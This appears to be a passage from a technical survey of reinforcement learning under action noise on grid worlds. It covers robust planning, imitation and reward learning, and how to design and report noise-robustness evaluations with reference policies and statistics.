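They tested this on a slippery grid. The agent tries to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and a slip leaves it in place. It has two versions of every move. One slips with a fixed probability $p$, and the other with an unknown probability between $q$ and $p$. Both have the same worst case, but only the second can do better. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, for example, a successful move takes 2 steps on average with the first version, and between 1.1 and 2 with the second.

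PRISM, a widely used program for analysing decision processes, does not distinguish between the two versions, and its choice depended largely on their order in the model. On a grid with 100 states, PRISM chose the better version in 89.9% of states when that version was always listed first, but in only 21.9% when it was always listed second. Abate and colleagues then ran the planner again, using the lowest slip probability and considering only policies that were already optimal in the worst case. This raised the share to 100% for every ordering. On a grid with 10,000 states, the second run added only about 10% to the computing time.

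This improvement does not make the worst case worse, but it applies only when policies tie exactly in the worst case. With adversarial slips at 0.05, the corridor's worst case is better than the ledge's by 0.118, so a best-effort planner would still take the corridor. Abate and colleagues mention policies that are close to optimal in the worst case as future work.

### One model for many slip levels

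Nikulski and colleagues also consider worst-case analysis too pessimistic. Their agent learns a model at a few slip levels and receives the true level at test time. Despite the name "robust successor features", the method doesn't plan for the worst case.

It relies on dynamics at different slip levels being able to share the same components. On the Russell and Norvig grid, every level of sideways slipping is a mixture of two fixed patterns, one in which the move works and one in which the agent goes to either side with equal probability. If the move works with probability 0.8, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The network learns how future outcomes depend on these weights, so the agent can choose actions for a new slip level without further training.

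Nikulski and colleagues trained it in four environments, which combined success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 with step costs of 0.02 and 0.2. They tested it at success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.95 and step costs from 0.01 to 0.2. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, averaged over five runs, compared with 86.7% for a standard successor-feature method trained in the same environments.

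The standard method has no input for the slip level. Its value estimates were most accurate when the success probability was slightly below 0.8, near the average of its two training levels, so training at both had taught it a compromise between them. A version of the new method trained only at a success probability of 0.8 scored about the same, 86.8%.

All the test levels fall within the training range, and none is free of slips, so the results don't show how much performance the method sacrifices under clean dynamics. The experimenter also has to know the slip level or estimate it from a few trial moves. If neither is possible, the agent would need a single policy that works acceptably at every level.

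### Preparing without any model of the noise

Two other methods train under clean dynamics, without modelling slips. Each changes the agent's objective in the hope that the resulting behaviour will also hold up under noise.

#### Keeping more than one route open

Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*, add a bonus for varied behaviour. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and the agent maximises its expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy. The best policy under this objective has the form

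$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}$$

where $Q$ includes future bonuses. Suppose that two routes are worth 0.90 and 0.82. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the agent takes the second one in about 2% of attempts, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ in about 31%. Unlike an agent that explores uniformly at random, it almost never steps off a ledge, because at these settings an action worth 0.96 less than the best one has a negligible probability.

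The test grid has a long route and a shorter, riskier one through a narrow passage between failure squares. A slip leaves the agent where it is. The agent planned with a slip probability of 0 and was then tested at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It can't see its position, only whether it is on a normal square, a failure square or the goal. Because it plans as if every move works, after a slip it is wrong about where it is and may turn too early. Slips would be almost harmless if it could see its position.

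Delecki and colleagues tried 30 values of $\lambda$. With the best value at each of the three slip levels, the average return was 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06 higher than that of a planner without the bonus, in a task where reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth −1. Someone who had to fix $\lambda$ in advance would probably gain less.

They measured how much the bonus hurts performance when conditions don't change, using a different task in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. The planner with the bonus at best matched the ordinary planner, and large values of $\lambda$ made its behaviour almost random and much worse. The bonus can't help an exact planner on the clean grid either, and it lowers the return whenever it leads the agent to take a worse route.

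#### Keeping behaviour regular

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, reward nearly the opposite quality, behaviour that is easy to predict. The total correlation of the variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_n)}\right]$$

Total correlation measures how much shorter a description of several variables becomes if it covers them together rather than one at a time. The agent gets a bonus for a high total correlation among its actions and its internal representations of the states. Since total correlation is hard to compute, the algorithm trains two models to predict the next state and action from the history, and rewards the agent when they predict well.

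You et al. trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks without noise, then added a small random error to every action during testing. Averaged over the tasks and 20 training runs, their agents' scores were higher than those of ordinary SAC agents at every noise level. Their method does not seem to have hurt performance under clean dynamics. Without noise, their agents beat SAC on five of the eight tasks, for example by 933 points to 683 on one that involves standing on a single leg, and never trailed it by more than 2 points.

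You et al. describe the effect as a tendency towards open-loop behaviour, such as a steady gait, though the agent can still react when necessary. A steady gait may absorb small errors in a robot's movements, but a fixed sequence of moves can't correct for slips on the cliff grid. The bonus would also do little to steer an agent away from the cliff. With a fixed start and no slips, a deterministic policy always produces the same trajectory, and if its internal representation is also deterministic, the total correlation is zero. The route along the edge and the route through the upper rows would then earn the same bonus.

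## Copying a route compared with learning what makes it good

The methods described so far need a hand-written reward. If nobody can write a good one, a person can demonstrate the task instead. The agent can then copy the recorded actions, or infer a reward that explains them and plan with it. Both approaches may earn the same return under clean dynamics but behave very differently when actions are randomly misdirected.

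### Copying actions from a clean recording

Copying an expert, which researchers call behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. On the cliff grid, a recording of the shortest route contains 13 such pairs. However many times that route is recorded, a table that copies the pairs has no entry for the 24 squares in the upper rows, and a neural network has to extrapolate to them from the squares along the edge.

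*DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) describes an early example from the late 1980s, when a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a car from images of the road. The human driver had always kept to the centre, so when the car drifted towards the side, the network had no examples of how to steer back.

They separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. Let $\ell$ measure how far the copy's action is from the expert's. The copy's average error in the states it visits itself is then

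$$\mathbb E_{\text{copy}}[\ell]=\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{copy}}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[\ell]\bigr)+\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[\ell]$$

where $\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}$ averages over the states the expert visits. The bracket is the covariate shift, the extra error that arises because the copy ends up in different states. If the copy learns the expert's policy perfectly, it visits the same states and the bracket is zero. In earlier simulations, Laskey and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning came close to this with enough data and a large enough network.

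However, that remedy assumes that the copy and the expert face the same dynamics. If slips occur only in the test, even a copy that makes no mistakes on the route ends up off it, in squares the recordings never covered.

### Recording how an expert recovers

One solution is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the current copy, asks the expert what it should have done in each state it reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This is easy on a small grid, where a program can compute the right answer for every square. Human experts find it harder because they have to judge an action without seeing its effect. In a study with ten participants, Laskey and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did better than DAgger.

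Their own method, DART, disturbs the expert instead:

1. The expert demonstrates the task while a program adds small random errors to its actions. The recording keeps the action that the expert intended.
2. A copy learns from these recordings.
3. The program compares the copy's actions with the expert's and adjusts the noise to resemble the copy's errors. For Gaussian noise, the variance should match the average squared difference between the two.
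4. The expert gives more demonstrations with the new noise.

The expert now has to correct small deviations, so the recordings show how to return to the route. On four simulated robots, DART performed as well as DAgger and needed much less computation. When four people taught a robot to reach for an object in a cluttered space, DART improved on behaviour cloning by 62%. Another robot learned from 50 demonstrations how to make a bed. When the researchers put unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot trained with DART spread the sheet over 97% of the bed, compared with 63% for behaviour cloning.

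None of these results measures performance under slippage. DART matches its noise to the copy's errors, but preparing a policy for slips would require noise that resembles the slips. If an expert demonstrates the edge route on the cliff grid with inclusive uniform slips at 0.1, an upward slip moves the expert into the next row in roughly a quarter of crossings. Reaching the top row usually takes two such slips, so the recordings contain far fewer examples from that row.

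The recordings also depend on how the expert responds to the noise. If the expert always heads straight back to the edge, the copy learns to recover, which reduces its off-route loss but not its risk loss. A human expert who notices the danger might walk one row higher, and the copy would learn that safer route too.

### What a clean route leaves open about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Unlike copying, it lets the agent plan again when the dynamics change. But the quality of the new plan depends on how accurate the inferred reward is in the states the agent has to compare, and a route demonstrated under clean dynamics may provide little information about those states.

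In the cliff grid, a demonstration of the shortest route reveals little about the penalty for falling. The route would be the same whether the penalty was 1 point or 100, because a fall also sends the agent back to the start. Even if a fall lost only 1 point, like any other step, the shortest route would avoid the cliff.

This ambiguity can lead a planner to choose the wrong route under noise. Take the earlier choice between a five-cell ledge and a nine-step corridor, and suppose that the true reward deducts an extra 10 points for a fall. An expert on the clean grid takes the ledge and never falls, so a learned reward can omit this penalty and still fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. If sideways slips then occur with probability 0.02, a planner that uses the learned reward still prefers the ledge, even if it knows the slip rule exactly. It values the ledge at 0.852, but the true value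 is 0.357, compared with 0.816 for the corridor.

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) notes that existing methods for transferring learned rewards struggle when the dynamics differ. Its method learns a reward from behaviour in two versions of each task, then uses it to train an agent in a third. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also seeks rewards that don't overfit to one environment, and notes that existing analyses of how best to teach a reward have focused on single environments.

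### Adding comparisons, ratings and stop signals

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to collect different kinds of feedback. *MAVRL*, the study whose noise rule appeared earlier, infers a reward $R$ from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. The researchers wrote a formula for how likely each kind of feedback $\mathcal D^{(m)}$ would be under a given reward, and combined the formulas with Bayes' rule:

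$$p(R\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(R)\prod_m p(\mathcal D^{(m)}\mid R)$$

Exact calculation is impractical, so a neural network learns an approximate mean and variance for the reward in each state. A second network estimates the action values used in the formulas for demonstrations and stops. The feedback comes from a program with access to the true reward, not from people.

Maps of the learned rewards on 10 × 10 grids show what each kind of feedback contributes. A reward learned from demonstrations has little uncertainty along the expert's route but is undetermined in large parts of the grid. Comparisons, in which the program picks the better of two short segments of play, cover more of the grid, but they can lead to high rewards for squares that the agent often passes through on the way to better ones. Ratings on a five-point scale locate the goal well but reveal little about the squares around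 it.

Stop signals mark the places to avoid. The program watches an agent play and may interrupt it after a bad move. Let $\Delta_t$ be the value the agent gave up at step $t$ by not taking the best action. If the program hasn't stopped the agent before step $\tau$, it does so then with probability

$$h_\tau=1-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\tau-t}\Delta_t\Bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the program is and $\rho$ how long a mistake counts. In the experiments, $\rho$ is 0.1. If a single mistake has $\lambda\Delta_t=1$, the chance of a stop is 63% on that step. If the agent makes no further mistakes and is still playing, the chance is about 10% on the next step and 1% on the one after. The timing of a stop therefore identifies the harmful move quite precisely, and moves into a cliff or trap are the ones that give up the most value.

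These values come from the clean dynamics, under which an agent can walk along a cliff edge without losing reward. A stop therefore marks only the cliff, not the squares beside it. A planner that knows the slip rule can still work out from the cliff's penalty which squares are dangerous.

The source of the feedback matters as well as its type. On the grids, the comparisons and ratings cover ten-step segments from an agent that moves at random, so they include many squares an expert would never visit. This wider coverage may explain some of their advantage over demonstrations in off-route states.

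### Scores on the clean grids

For the main experiment on the grids, the researchers used 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stop observations. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored that policy with the true reward. The table gives averages over ten runs, on the scale where 0 matches random play and 100 matches an approximately optimal clean policy.

| Feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
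|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20.4 | 4.9 | 49.7 |
| Demonstration | 62.6 | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| Ratings | 41.3 | 35.0 | 60.5 |
| Stops | 37.4 | 35.0 | 56.1 |
| Comparisons and stops | 60.3 | 45.0 | 64.1 |
| Demonstration and stops | 72.2 | 75.0 | 69.6 |
| Ratings and stops | 72.8 | 65.0 | 76.2 |
| All four | 90.8 | 70.0 | 83.1 |

Adding stops to any other single kind of feedback raised the score on all three grids. The largest gain, 54 points, came from adding them to the demonstration on the trap grid.

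But every combination also contains more feedback than any of its parts. The reward learned from all four kinds uses 385 items, while the one learned from the demonstration uses one. More feedback of one kind can help as much as a mixture. With 128 ratings instead of 64, ratings alone scored 75.0 on the sparse grid and 91.9 on the trap grid, higher than the table's scores for all four kinds combined. The mixture remained clearly ahead only on the cliff grid, where ratings alone scored 75.0.

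The averages also seem unstable. On the cliff grid, the score for training on demonstrations alone fell from 62.6 with one demonstration to 32.0 with two, though extra data should not make the task harder to learn.

According to the paper, combining all four kinds gives the best result, or one within 1% of it, in five of six environments. Its table supports this in only three: the cliff grid, the trap grid and Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.6, while all four kinds together scored 80.4.

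The researchers also compared the learned rewards directly with the true one using EPIC distance, which is zero if two rewards differ only in scale or certain other ways. On the cliff grid, the demonstration produced the highest clean score of any single kind of feedback but the largest distance of all 11 combinations, 0.646. All four kinds together had a distance of 0.468. So a reward can lead to a fairly good clean policy even if it describes the task poorly.

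### Freezing a reward and freezing a policy

In the noise tests, the researchers raised the probability that a different, random action would replace the chosen one from 0 to 0.8, the chance level on these grids. On the cliff grid, returns fell quickly for the imitation baseline and for rewards learned from a single kind of feedback, while the reward learned from all four kinds kept a higher average return. The intermediate results appear only as curves.

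The imitation baseline was a policy that had learned from clean demonstrations and was then frozen, so it could not adapt to the noise. The learned rewards were also frozen, but the researchers used each one to train a new policy in each noisy environment, which meant those policies could adapt.

This difference alone can produce a large gap. In the earlier ledge example, without the extra penalty, a fixed policy that is optimal without slips trails a planner given the true reward and slip rule by 0.309 at a slip probability of 0.2, only because it cannot change its route. The comparison with imitation in *MAVRL* therefore shows the benefit of a reward combined with retraining, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on a learned reward would withstand unexpected slips better than a copied one.

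A closer comparison would train a policy on the learned reward under clean dynamics, freeze it, and test it alongside the policy that copies the route. The method learns action values along with the reward, and a policy that acts on those values without retraining could be frozen and tested too.

The comparisons between learned rewards are fairer, because each reward was used to train a new policy, but the rewards were learned from different amounts of feedback. According to the documentation for the code released with *MAVRL*, the noise tests reuse the reward models from the main comparison, in which one reward was learned from 385 items of feedback and another from a single item.

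If the curves start near the clean scores in the table, the reward learned from all four kinds starts at about 91 on the cliff grid and the demonstration's reward at about 63. All curves reach 0 at the chance level, so the combined reward loses more points in total. A higher return in the middle could partly reflect its higher starting score, so the share of the clean return that each reward retains would be a better measure of robustness. The curves also don't show how much of the loss was avoidable, which would require the return of a policy trained on the true reward at each noise level.

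The researchers ran similar tests with a changed pendulum in Acrobot and with stronger gravity and wind in Lunar Lander. The imitation baseline again lost much of its return, and the combined reward held up better. These changes alter the effects of actions without replacing the actions, but the methods differ in retraining here too.

### When the expert and the learner face different dynamics

An earlier study, *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022), considers an expert that acts in the real environment and a learner that trains in an imperfect simulator. The learner's policy must then work in the real environment without retraining. Viano and colleagues point out that an existing method can recover a reward that transfers to new dynamics, but that it requires retraining a policy there.

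| Test | Expert acts in | Policy trains in | Test takes place in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAVRL*, imitation | Clean dynamics | Clean recordings only | Noisy dynamics |
| *MAVRL*, learned reward | Clean dynamics | Noisy dynamics | Noisy dynamics |
| Viano and colleagues | Real environment | Simulator | Real environment |

The learner is given the states the expert passed through but not the expert's actions. This suits a change in dynamics, because an action that worked in one environment may have a different effect in another. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's movements between states from the learner's, and the learner is trained to make its own indistinguishable from the expert's.

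To prepare for errors in the simulator, the learner trains against an opponent that takes over each action with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the most harmful move, as in the robust planning described earlier. The learner therefore practises returning to the expert's movements after a disturbance, which it cannot learn from a recording of a smooth run.

Viano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose body mass or joint friction changed between training and testing. With a suitable $\alpha$, the policies transferred better than those trained with the same imitation method without an opponent. Choosing $\alpha$ required some access to the real environment, though much less than retraining would.

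Their expert had already adapted to the test dynamics, but an expert on a clean grid has not. If the clean-grid expert walks along the cliff edge because its moves never slip, a learner that matches its movements will also try to stay on the edge. Practice against an opponent could teach the learner to return to the edge after a slip, but the recordings contain no reason to prefer the row above.

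## How to design and report an evaluation under noisy dynamics

Many noise tests are hard to interpret because they leave out a comparison. *MAVRL*, for example, compares a frozen policy only with retrained ones. Other studies report how much return a policy lost but not how much the best policy would have lost. An experimenter can avoid these problems on a grid small enough to solve exactly by following a few steps in order.

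### The claim and what stays frozen

The first step is to write down the claim, because it determines what the experimenter has to repeat. Showing that one policy recovers from slips on a particular map requires many episodes with that policy, while showing that PPO without slips produces policies that recover from them requires many training runs. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare this to the difference between one rat and its subspecies, calling the individual an agent and the process that produces it an algorithm.

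The claim should also specify what changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of a task that can change:

- the distribution of starting states
- the way a state produces an observation
- the way the hardware or software carries out the policy, for example with lower numerical precision
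- the transition dynamics
- the reward

They separately record whether the change happens between training and testing, during ongoing learning, or both. Under this scheme, slippage with a frozen policy is a change in the transition dynamics between training and testing.

The experimenter should also define "frozen." Many programs rescale observations using a running average, as Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) did for PPO in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the average keeps updating during the test, the policy changes even though its network doesn't. The experimenter should also state whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one.

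Small settings in the code can matter as much as the algorithm. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that DQN's Atari scores can change greatly depending on whether an episode ends when the player loses a life. Of four common software libraries, two end it there by default. For a slip test, a reader needs to know the exact rule for replacing actions, whether the reward depends on the chosen or the executed action, the discount factors used for training and scoring, and any limit on episode length.

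Castro also recommends tuning and evaluating an algorithm on different tasks. This matters here because an experimenter who keeps whichever policy scores best under slips has selected it for the noisy environment, even if the policy never trained there.

### Three maps that separate the causes

Three small maps can show why a policy loses return if each isolates a different cause, which a single map can't do. In all three, reaching the goal earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.02, and a fall ends the episode.

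- **Detour.** The agent can take the five-cell ledge or the nine-step corridor from the earlier example. A policy that ignores slips takes the ledge, so this map measures risk loss.
- **Hall.** A room has three rows and seven columns, with walls all around. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the middle row, six moves apart. No slip can do lasting harm, but a policy pushed into an outer row has to get back to the middle, so this map measures off-route loss.
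- **Ledge.** The agent can only take the ledge because the corridor is closed. No policy can avoid the risk.

A policy that chooses "forward" everywhere earns the highest possible clean return in the hall, 0.88, without using any information about its position. After a slip into an outer row, it walks to the end wall, next to the goal, and pushes against the wall.

### Noise levels and slip rules

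The experimenter should test each policy at several slip probabilities, such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The test at zero confirms that the policy works under clean dynamics. Small values matter because the best route can change at a low slip probability. On the detour map with sideways slips, for example, the corridor becomes better at about 0.036. The values stop at 0.6 because, under exclusive uniform slips, all policies earn nearly the same return close to chance level.

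An evaluation needs at least two slip rules because each leads the agent to different states, and the rules should misdirect the same share of moves. At a setting of 0.2, sideways slips and exclusive uniform slips both misdirect 20% of moves, but on the ledge, sideways slips push the agent over the edge on 10% of steps and exclusive uniform slips on 6.7%. Sticky actions would be a poor choice as the only rule because they wouldn't lower the score of the policy that always chooses "forward".

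Zhao and colleagues summarise a noise sweep by the area under the curve of return against noise. This is convenient when the real environment's noise level is unknown, but the ranking of policies can depend on the range of noise levels tested. On the detour map with sideways slips, the ledge averages 0.876 and the corridor 0.818 over slip probabilities of 0 and 0.02. Over probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the ledge averages 0.678 and the corridor 0.798. Evaluations should therefore report the full curve alongside any summary.

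The clean return cannot replace the sweep. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five simulated control tasks, each with four kinds of noise or other changes. In 18 of the 20 cases, variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. With only seven variants per case, most of these correlations are weak evidence individually. For action noise, the correlation was negative on all five tasks, but it was statistically significant by itself only on HalfCheetah, a running robot.

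### Reference policies

For each map, slip rule and slip probability, the experimenter computes the returns of three policies.

1. The noise-optimal policy $N$ comes from value iteration with the slip rule in the transition function.
2. The clean-optimal policy $C$ comes from value iteration without slips. The experimenter then keeps its actions fixed and computes its return with slips.
3. The uniformly random policy $R$ picks each action equally often.

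For $C$ and $R$, the update averages over the policy's own choices instead of taking the best one:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_b K(b\mid s,a)\,x(s,b)$$

Here $x(s,b)$ is again the value of executing action $b$ in state $s$. If the test has a step limit, the calculation needs the same limit.

Some quick checks can reveal programming errors. $N$ must never score below $C$, and the two must match at a slip probability of zero. Under uniform or sideways slips, $R$ must earn the same return at every noise level, because a random move is still random after it is randomly misdirected.

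The differences between these returns give the unavoidable loss, the risk loss and the off-route loss defined earlier. If the tested policy isn't optimal from the start under clean dynamics, the off-route loss includes its mistakes on the nominal route too, so the experimenter should also report its clean shortfall, $J_0(C)-J_0(T)$.

When the noise-optimal return $N$ can't be computed, as in Atari games, the return of an agent trained under the test noise gives a lower bound on $N$, and therefore an upper bound on the unavoidable loss. If that agent is poorly trained, the task will look harder than it is.

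### What to divide the return by

To compare maps with different rewards, researchers often divide by the clean return. Wibowo and colleagues calculate the relative loss as

$$\frac{\text{clean return}-\text{noisy return}}{\text{clean return}}$$

This can make a policy look worst where it can't improve. The table shows the policy that always chooses "forward", with a sideways slip probability of 0.2.

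| | Hall | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Return with slips | 0.736 | 0.466 |
| Noise-optimal return | 0.834 | 0.466 |
| Share of clean return | 84% | 52% |
| Share of noise-optimal return | 88% | 100% |

Dividing the policy's noisy return by the noise-optimal return correctly shows that no policy could do better on the ledge, while in the hall this one loses almost 0.1 points by pushing against a wall. Comparing its noisy return with its clean return instead makes the policy seem to cope much better in the hall.

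Both ratios fail when returns are negative. On the cliff grid, the route along the edge scores −13 without slips and about −46 with an inclusive slip probability of 0.1. The relative loss is then −254%, which would normally indicate a large improvement. Wibowo and colleagues calculate relative loss only where the clean return is positive.

Measuring from the random policy's return avoids the problem:

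$$\text{score}=\frac{J_e(T)-J_e(R)}{J_e(N)-J_e(R)}$$

The score is 1 for the policy that is optimal under noise and 0 for random play. It excludes the loss that no policy can avoid under noise, which the scale in *MAVRL* includes because its upper end is the clean optimum.

This score can make mistakes look small if random play is very bad. In the hall, a random policy needs about 99 steps on average and earns −0.975. The policy that always chooses "forward" then scores 0.95, because its mistake adds only about five steps, which is small compared with 99. A report should therefore also give the three losses in points. Near chance level, the denominator approaches zero, so small errors in the estimated return can change the score greatly.

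### Recording slips and recoveries

Because the average return doesn't show where a policy fails, the program should record the state, the chosen action, the executed action and the next state for every slip. The experimenter can then separate slips that changed nothing, slips that ended the episode and slips that moved the agent off its route.

To test whether the policy can recover from a slip, the program can save a copy of the environment after the slip and let the policy continue from there without further slips, which could ruin a good recovery or free a stuck policy. The policy recovers if it reaches the goal within a set number of steps. The program should also run $C$ from the same state, because a failure shouldn't count against the policy if recovery was impossible.

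In the hall, with a sideways slip probability of 0.2, the whole off-route loss could be explained from such a log. The policy that always chooses "forward" ends up against the wall beside the goal in 57% of attempts. It pushes there for ten steps on average until a slip carries it into the goal, while $C$ needs 1.4 steps from the same square. The policy loses 0.172 points over the extra 8.6 steps, and 57% of that is 0.098, its off-route loss.

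### Starting the policy off its route

A log covers only the states that slips reached. To measure how well the policy acts in a state separately from how often noise leads there, the experimenter can start the policy in every off-route state and run it without slips. On a larger map, a sample of these states is enough, including some reached by random actions or in other agents' runs.

In the hall, the policy that always chooses "forward" reaches the goal from none of the 14 squares in the outer rows, while $C$ reaches it from all of them. The always-forward policy cannot recover on its own, yet it earns 88% of the best possible return with slips because the slips move it out of those rows.

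The plain average over off-route states shows how much of the map the policy has learned. An average weighted by how often each state appears in the slip log shows how much the policy's gaps matter at one noise level. Both are useful because a policy can do well on the weighted average and badly on the plain one, and a different slip rule may then lead it into states it handles badly.

### Training runs and episodes

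For one frozen policy, more episodes give a more precise result. If it succeeds in 80% of 1,000 episodes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}=0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. For a claim about a training method, the unit is the training run. If the true success rates of different runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error for $n$ runs with $m$ episodes each is approximately

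$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}}$$

where $p$ is the average success rate. With $p = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten runs of 1,000 episodes, this is 3.2 points. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give 0.4 points, eight times too small. Twenty runs of only 100 episodes give a standard error of 2.4 points, so more runs help more than longer tests.

Smaller differences between methods take many more runs to detect. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes 16 runs of each, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the required number of runs roughly quadruples in each case.

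Using very few runs can also make results look more precise than they are. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a set of simulated robot tasks, trained each method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

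Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed runs many times, make few assumptions about the distribution of scores. Patterson and colleagues recommend them as a default, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that they are too narrow with only three runs.

A noise sweep also involves many comparisons. Testing two methods against each other on three maps, with two slip rules and six nonzero noise levels, takes 36. Even if the methods were equally good, about two of these comparisons would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends correcting for this. Choosing one main comparison before the test also helps.

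### Sharing random draws between policies

Two policies may earn different returns because one had more slips. To reduce this effect, the program can draw two random numbers in advance for each step of each episode and use the same numbers for every policy. The first number determines whether a slip occurs, and the second determines which action replaces the chosen one. If the program also reuses the numbers across noise levels, any step with a slip at 0.1 will also have one at 0.2, as long as both episodes are still running.

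*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if two policies' returns have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, sharing random draws between them multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by $1-\rho$. For two policies that each succeed in 80% of 1,000 episodes, a correlation of 0.75 reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

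In Sharma's simulated economy, the correlations between two government policies ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 shared seeds. They could be much lower on a grid, where the same sideways slip can push an agent off a ledge under one policy and harmlessly into a corridor wall under another. If the correlation is negative, sharing draws makes the comparison less precise, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) includes a counterexample to the idea that sharing always helps. Calculating the standard error from the differences between the policies in each episode accounts for the correlation, whatever its sign.

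Training methods can be compared the same way, by computing one difference per training seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 training seeds for all variants of a method. It averages the 50 differences and resamples the seeds to obtain an interval.

### The lower tail

On the ledge, with a sideways slip probability of 0.2, a policy that always goes forward earns an average return of 0.466, but no attempt scores close to that. It reaches the goal in 55% of attempts, with an average return of 0.89, and falls in the rest, with an average return of −0.06. Castro recommends publishing full distributions of returns for reasons like this. A shorter option is to report the average return of the worst 20% of attempts, known as conditional value at risk.

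The worst training runs need separate attention. Patterson and colleagues describe a task, PuddleWorld, on which about 5% of DQN's training runs ended up performing very poorly. A set of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time, which makes DQN look better and more consistent than it is. An experimenter would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Averages that drop the best and worst quarters of the runs would remove such failures even when they appear. Patterson and colleagues consider these trimmed averages more useful across a collection of games, where a few trivial or nearly impossible games can distort the result. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) instead reports the 20th percentile alongside the mean and median for a set of Atari games.

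Step limits can hide failures too. Patterson and colleagues found that a limit of 200 steps in Mountain Car made an algorithm look better and less variable than a limit of 10,000. In the hall, a policy might push against the side wall whenever it is in an outer row. Under sideways slips, it would never get back to the middle. A limit of 100 steps would cap its loss at 2 points and a limit of 1,000 at 20, so its average return would depend mainly on the limit. A report should state how many attempts ended at the step limit.

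### What one kind of noise leaves untested

A policy that withstands slips may still fail under another disturbance. The clearest figures come from *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 60 tasks for testing policies under disturbances. It distinguishes noise during both training and testing from noise during testing alone. Wibowo and colleagues list the results for PPO on HalfCheetah, trained without noise and tested with small random errors in either its actions or its observations.

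| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with action noise | Return with observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 3,790 | 901 |
| 0.15 | 3,072 | 616 |

At a standard deviation of 0.10, action noise lowered the return by 34% and observation noise lowered it by 84%. But Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal standard deviations don't make the two kinds of noise equally severe. An error of 0.1 in a motor command and an error of 0.1 in a measured joint angle are different quantities.

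Action noise can also reduce returns more than observation noise does. Zhao and colleagues trained PPO without noise on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and then tested it with noise. At a standard deviation of 0.2, its return was 2,096 with action noise and 2,522 with observation noise, compared with about 3,700 without noise. At 0.4, the returns were nearly equal, at 920 and 938. The Robust Gymnasium results therefore don't show that policies in general cope better with action noise.

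Wibowo and colleagues warn that good performance under one change does not establish robustness to others. Their experiment on a 30 × 30 grid supports this for agents that keep learning. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the task and scored each agent's adaptation from 0 to 1. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.837 and PPO 0.386. When the starting position moved to another side of the grid, DQN scored 0.449 and PPO 0.569. The exact ranking is uncertain because each condition had five runs and the scores varied a lot.

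### An illustrative report

The report below is illustrative. Its reference returns are exact, but the training runs are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | PPO trained without slips learns to act correctly in the off-route states that slips reach |
| Training | 20 runs on each of the three maps, without slips |
| Frozen during the test | Network and observation scaling; the policy takes its most likely action |
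| Slip rules | Sideways and exclusive uniform; the replacement always differs from the chosen action |
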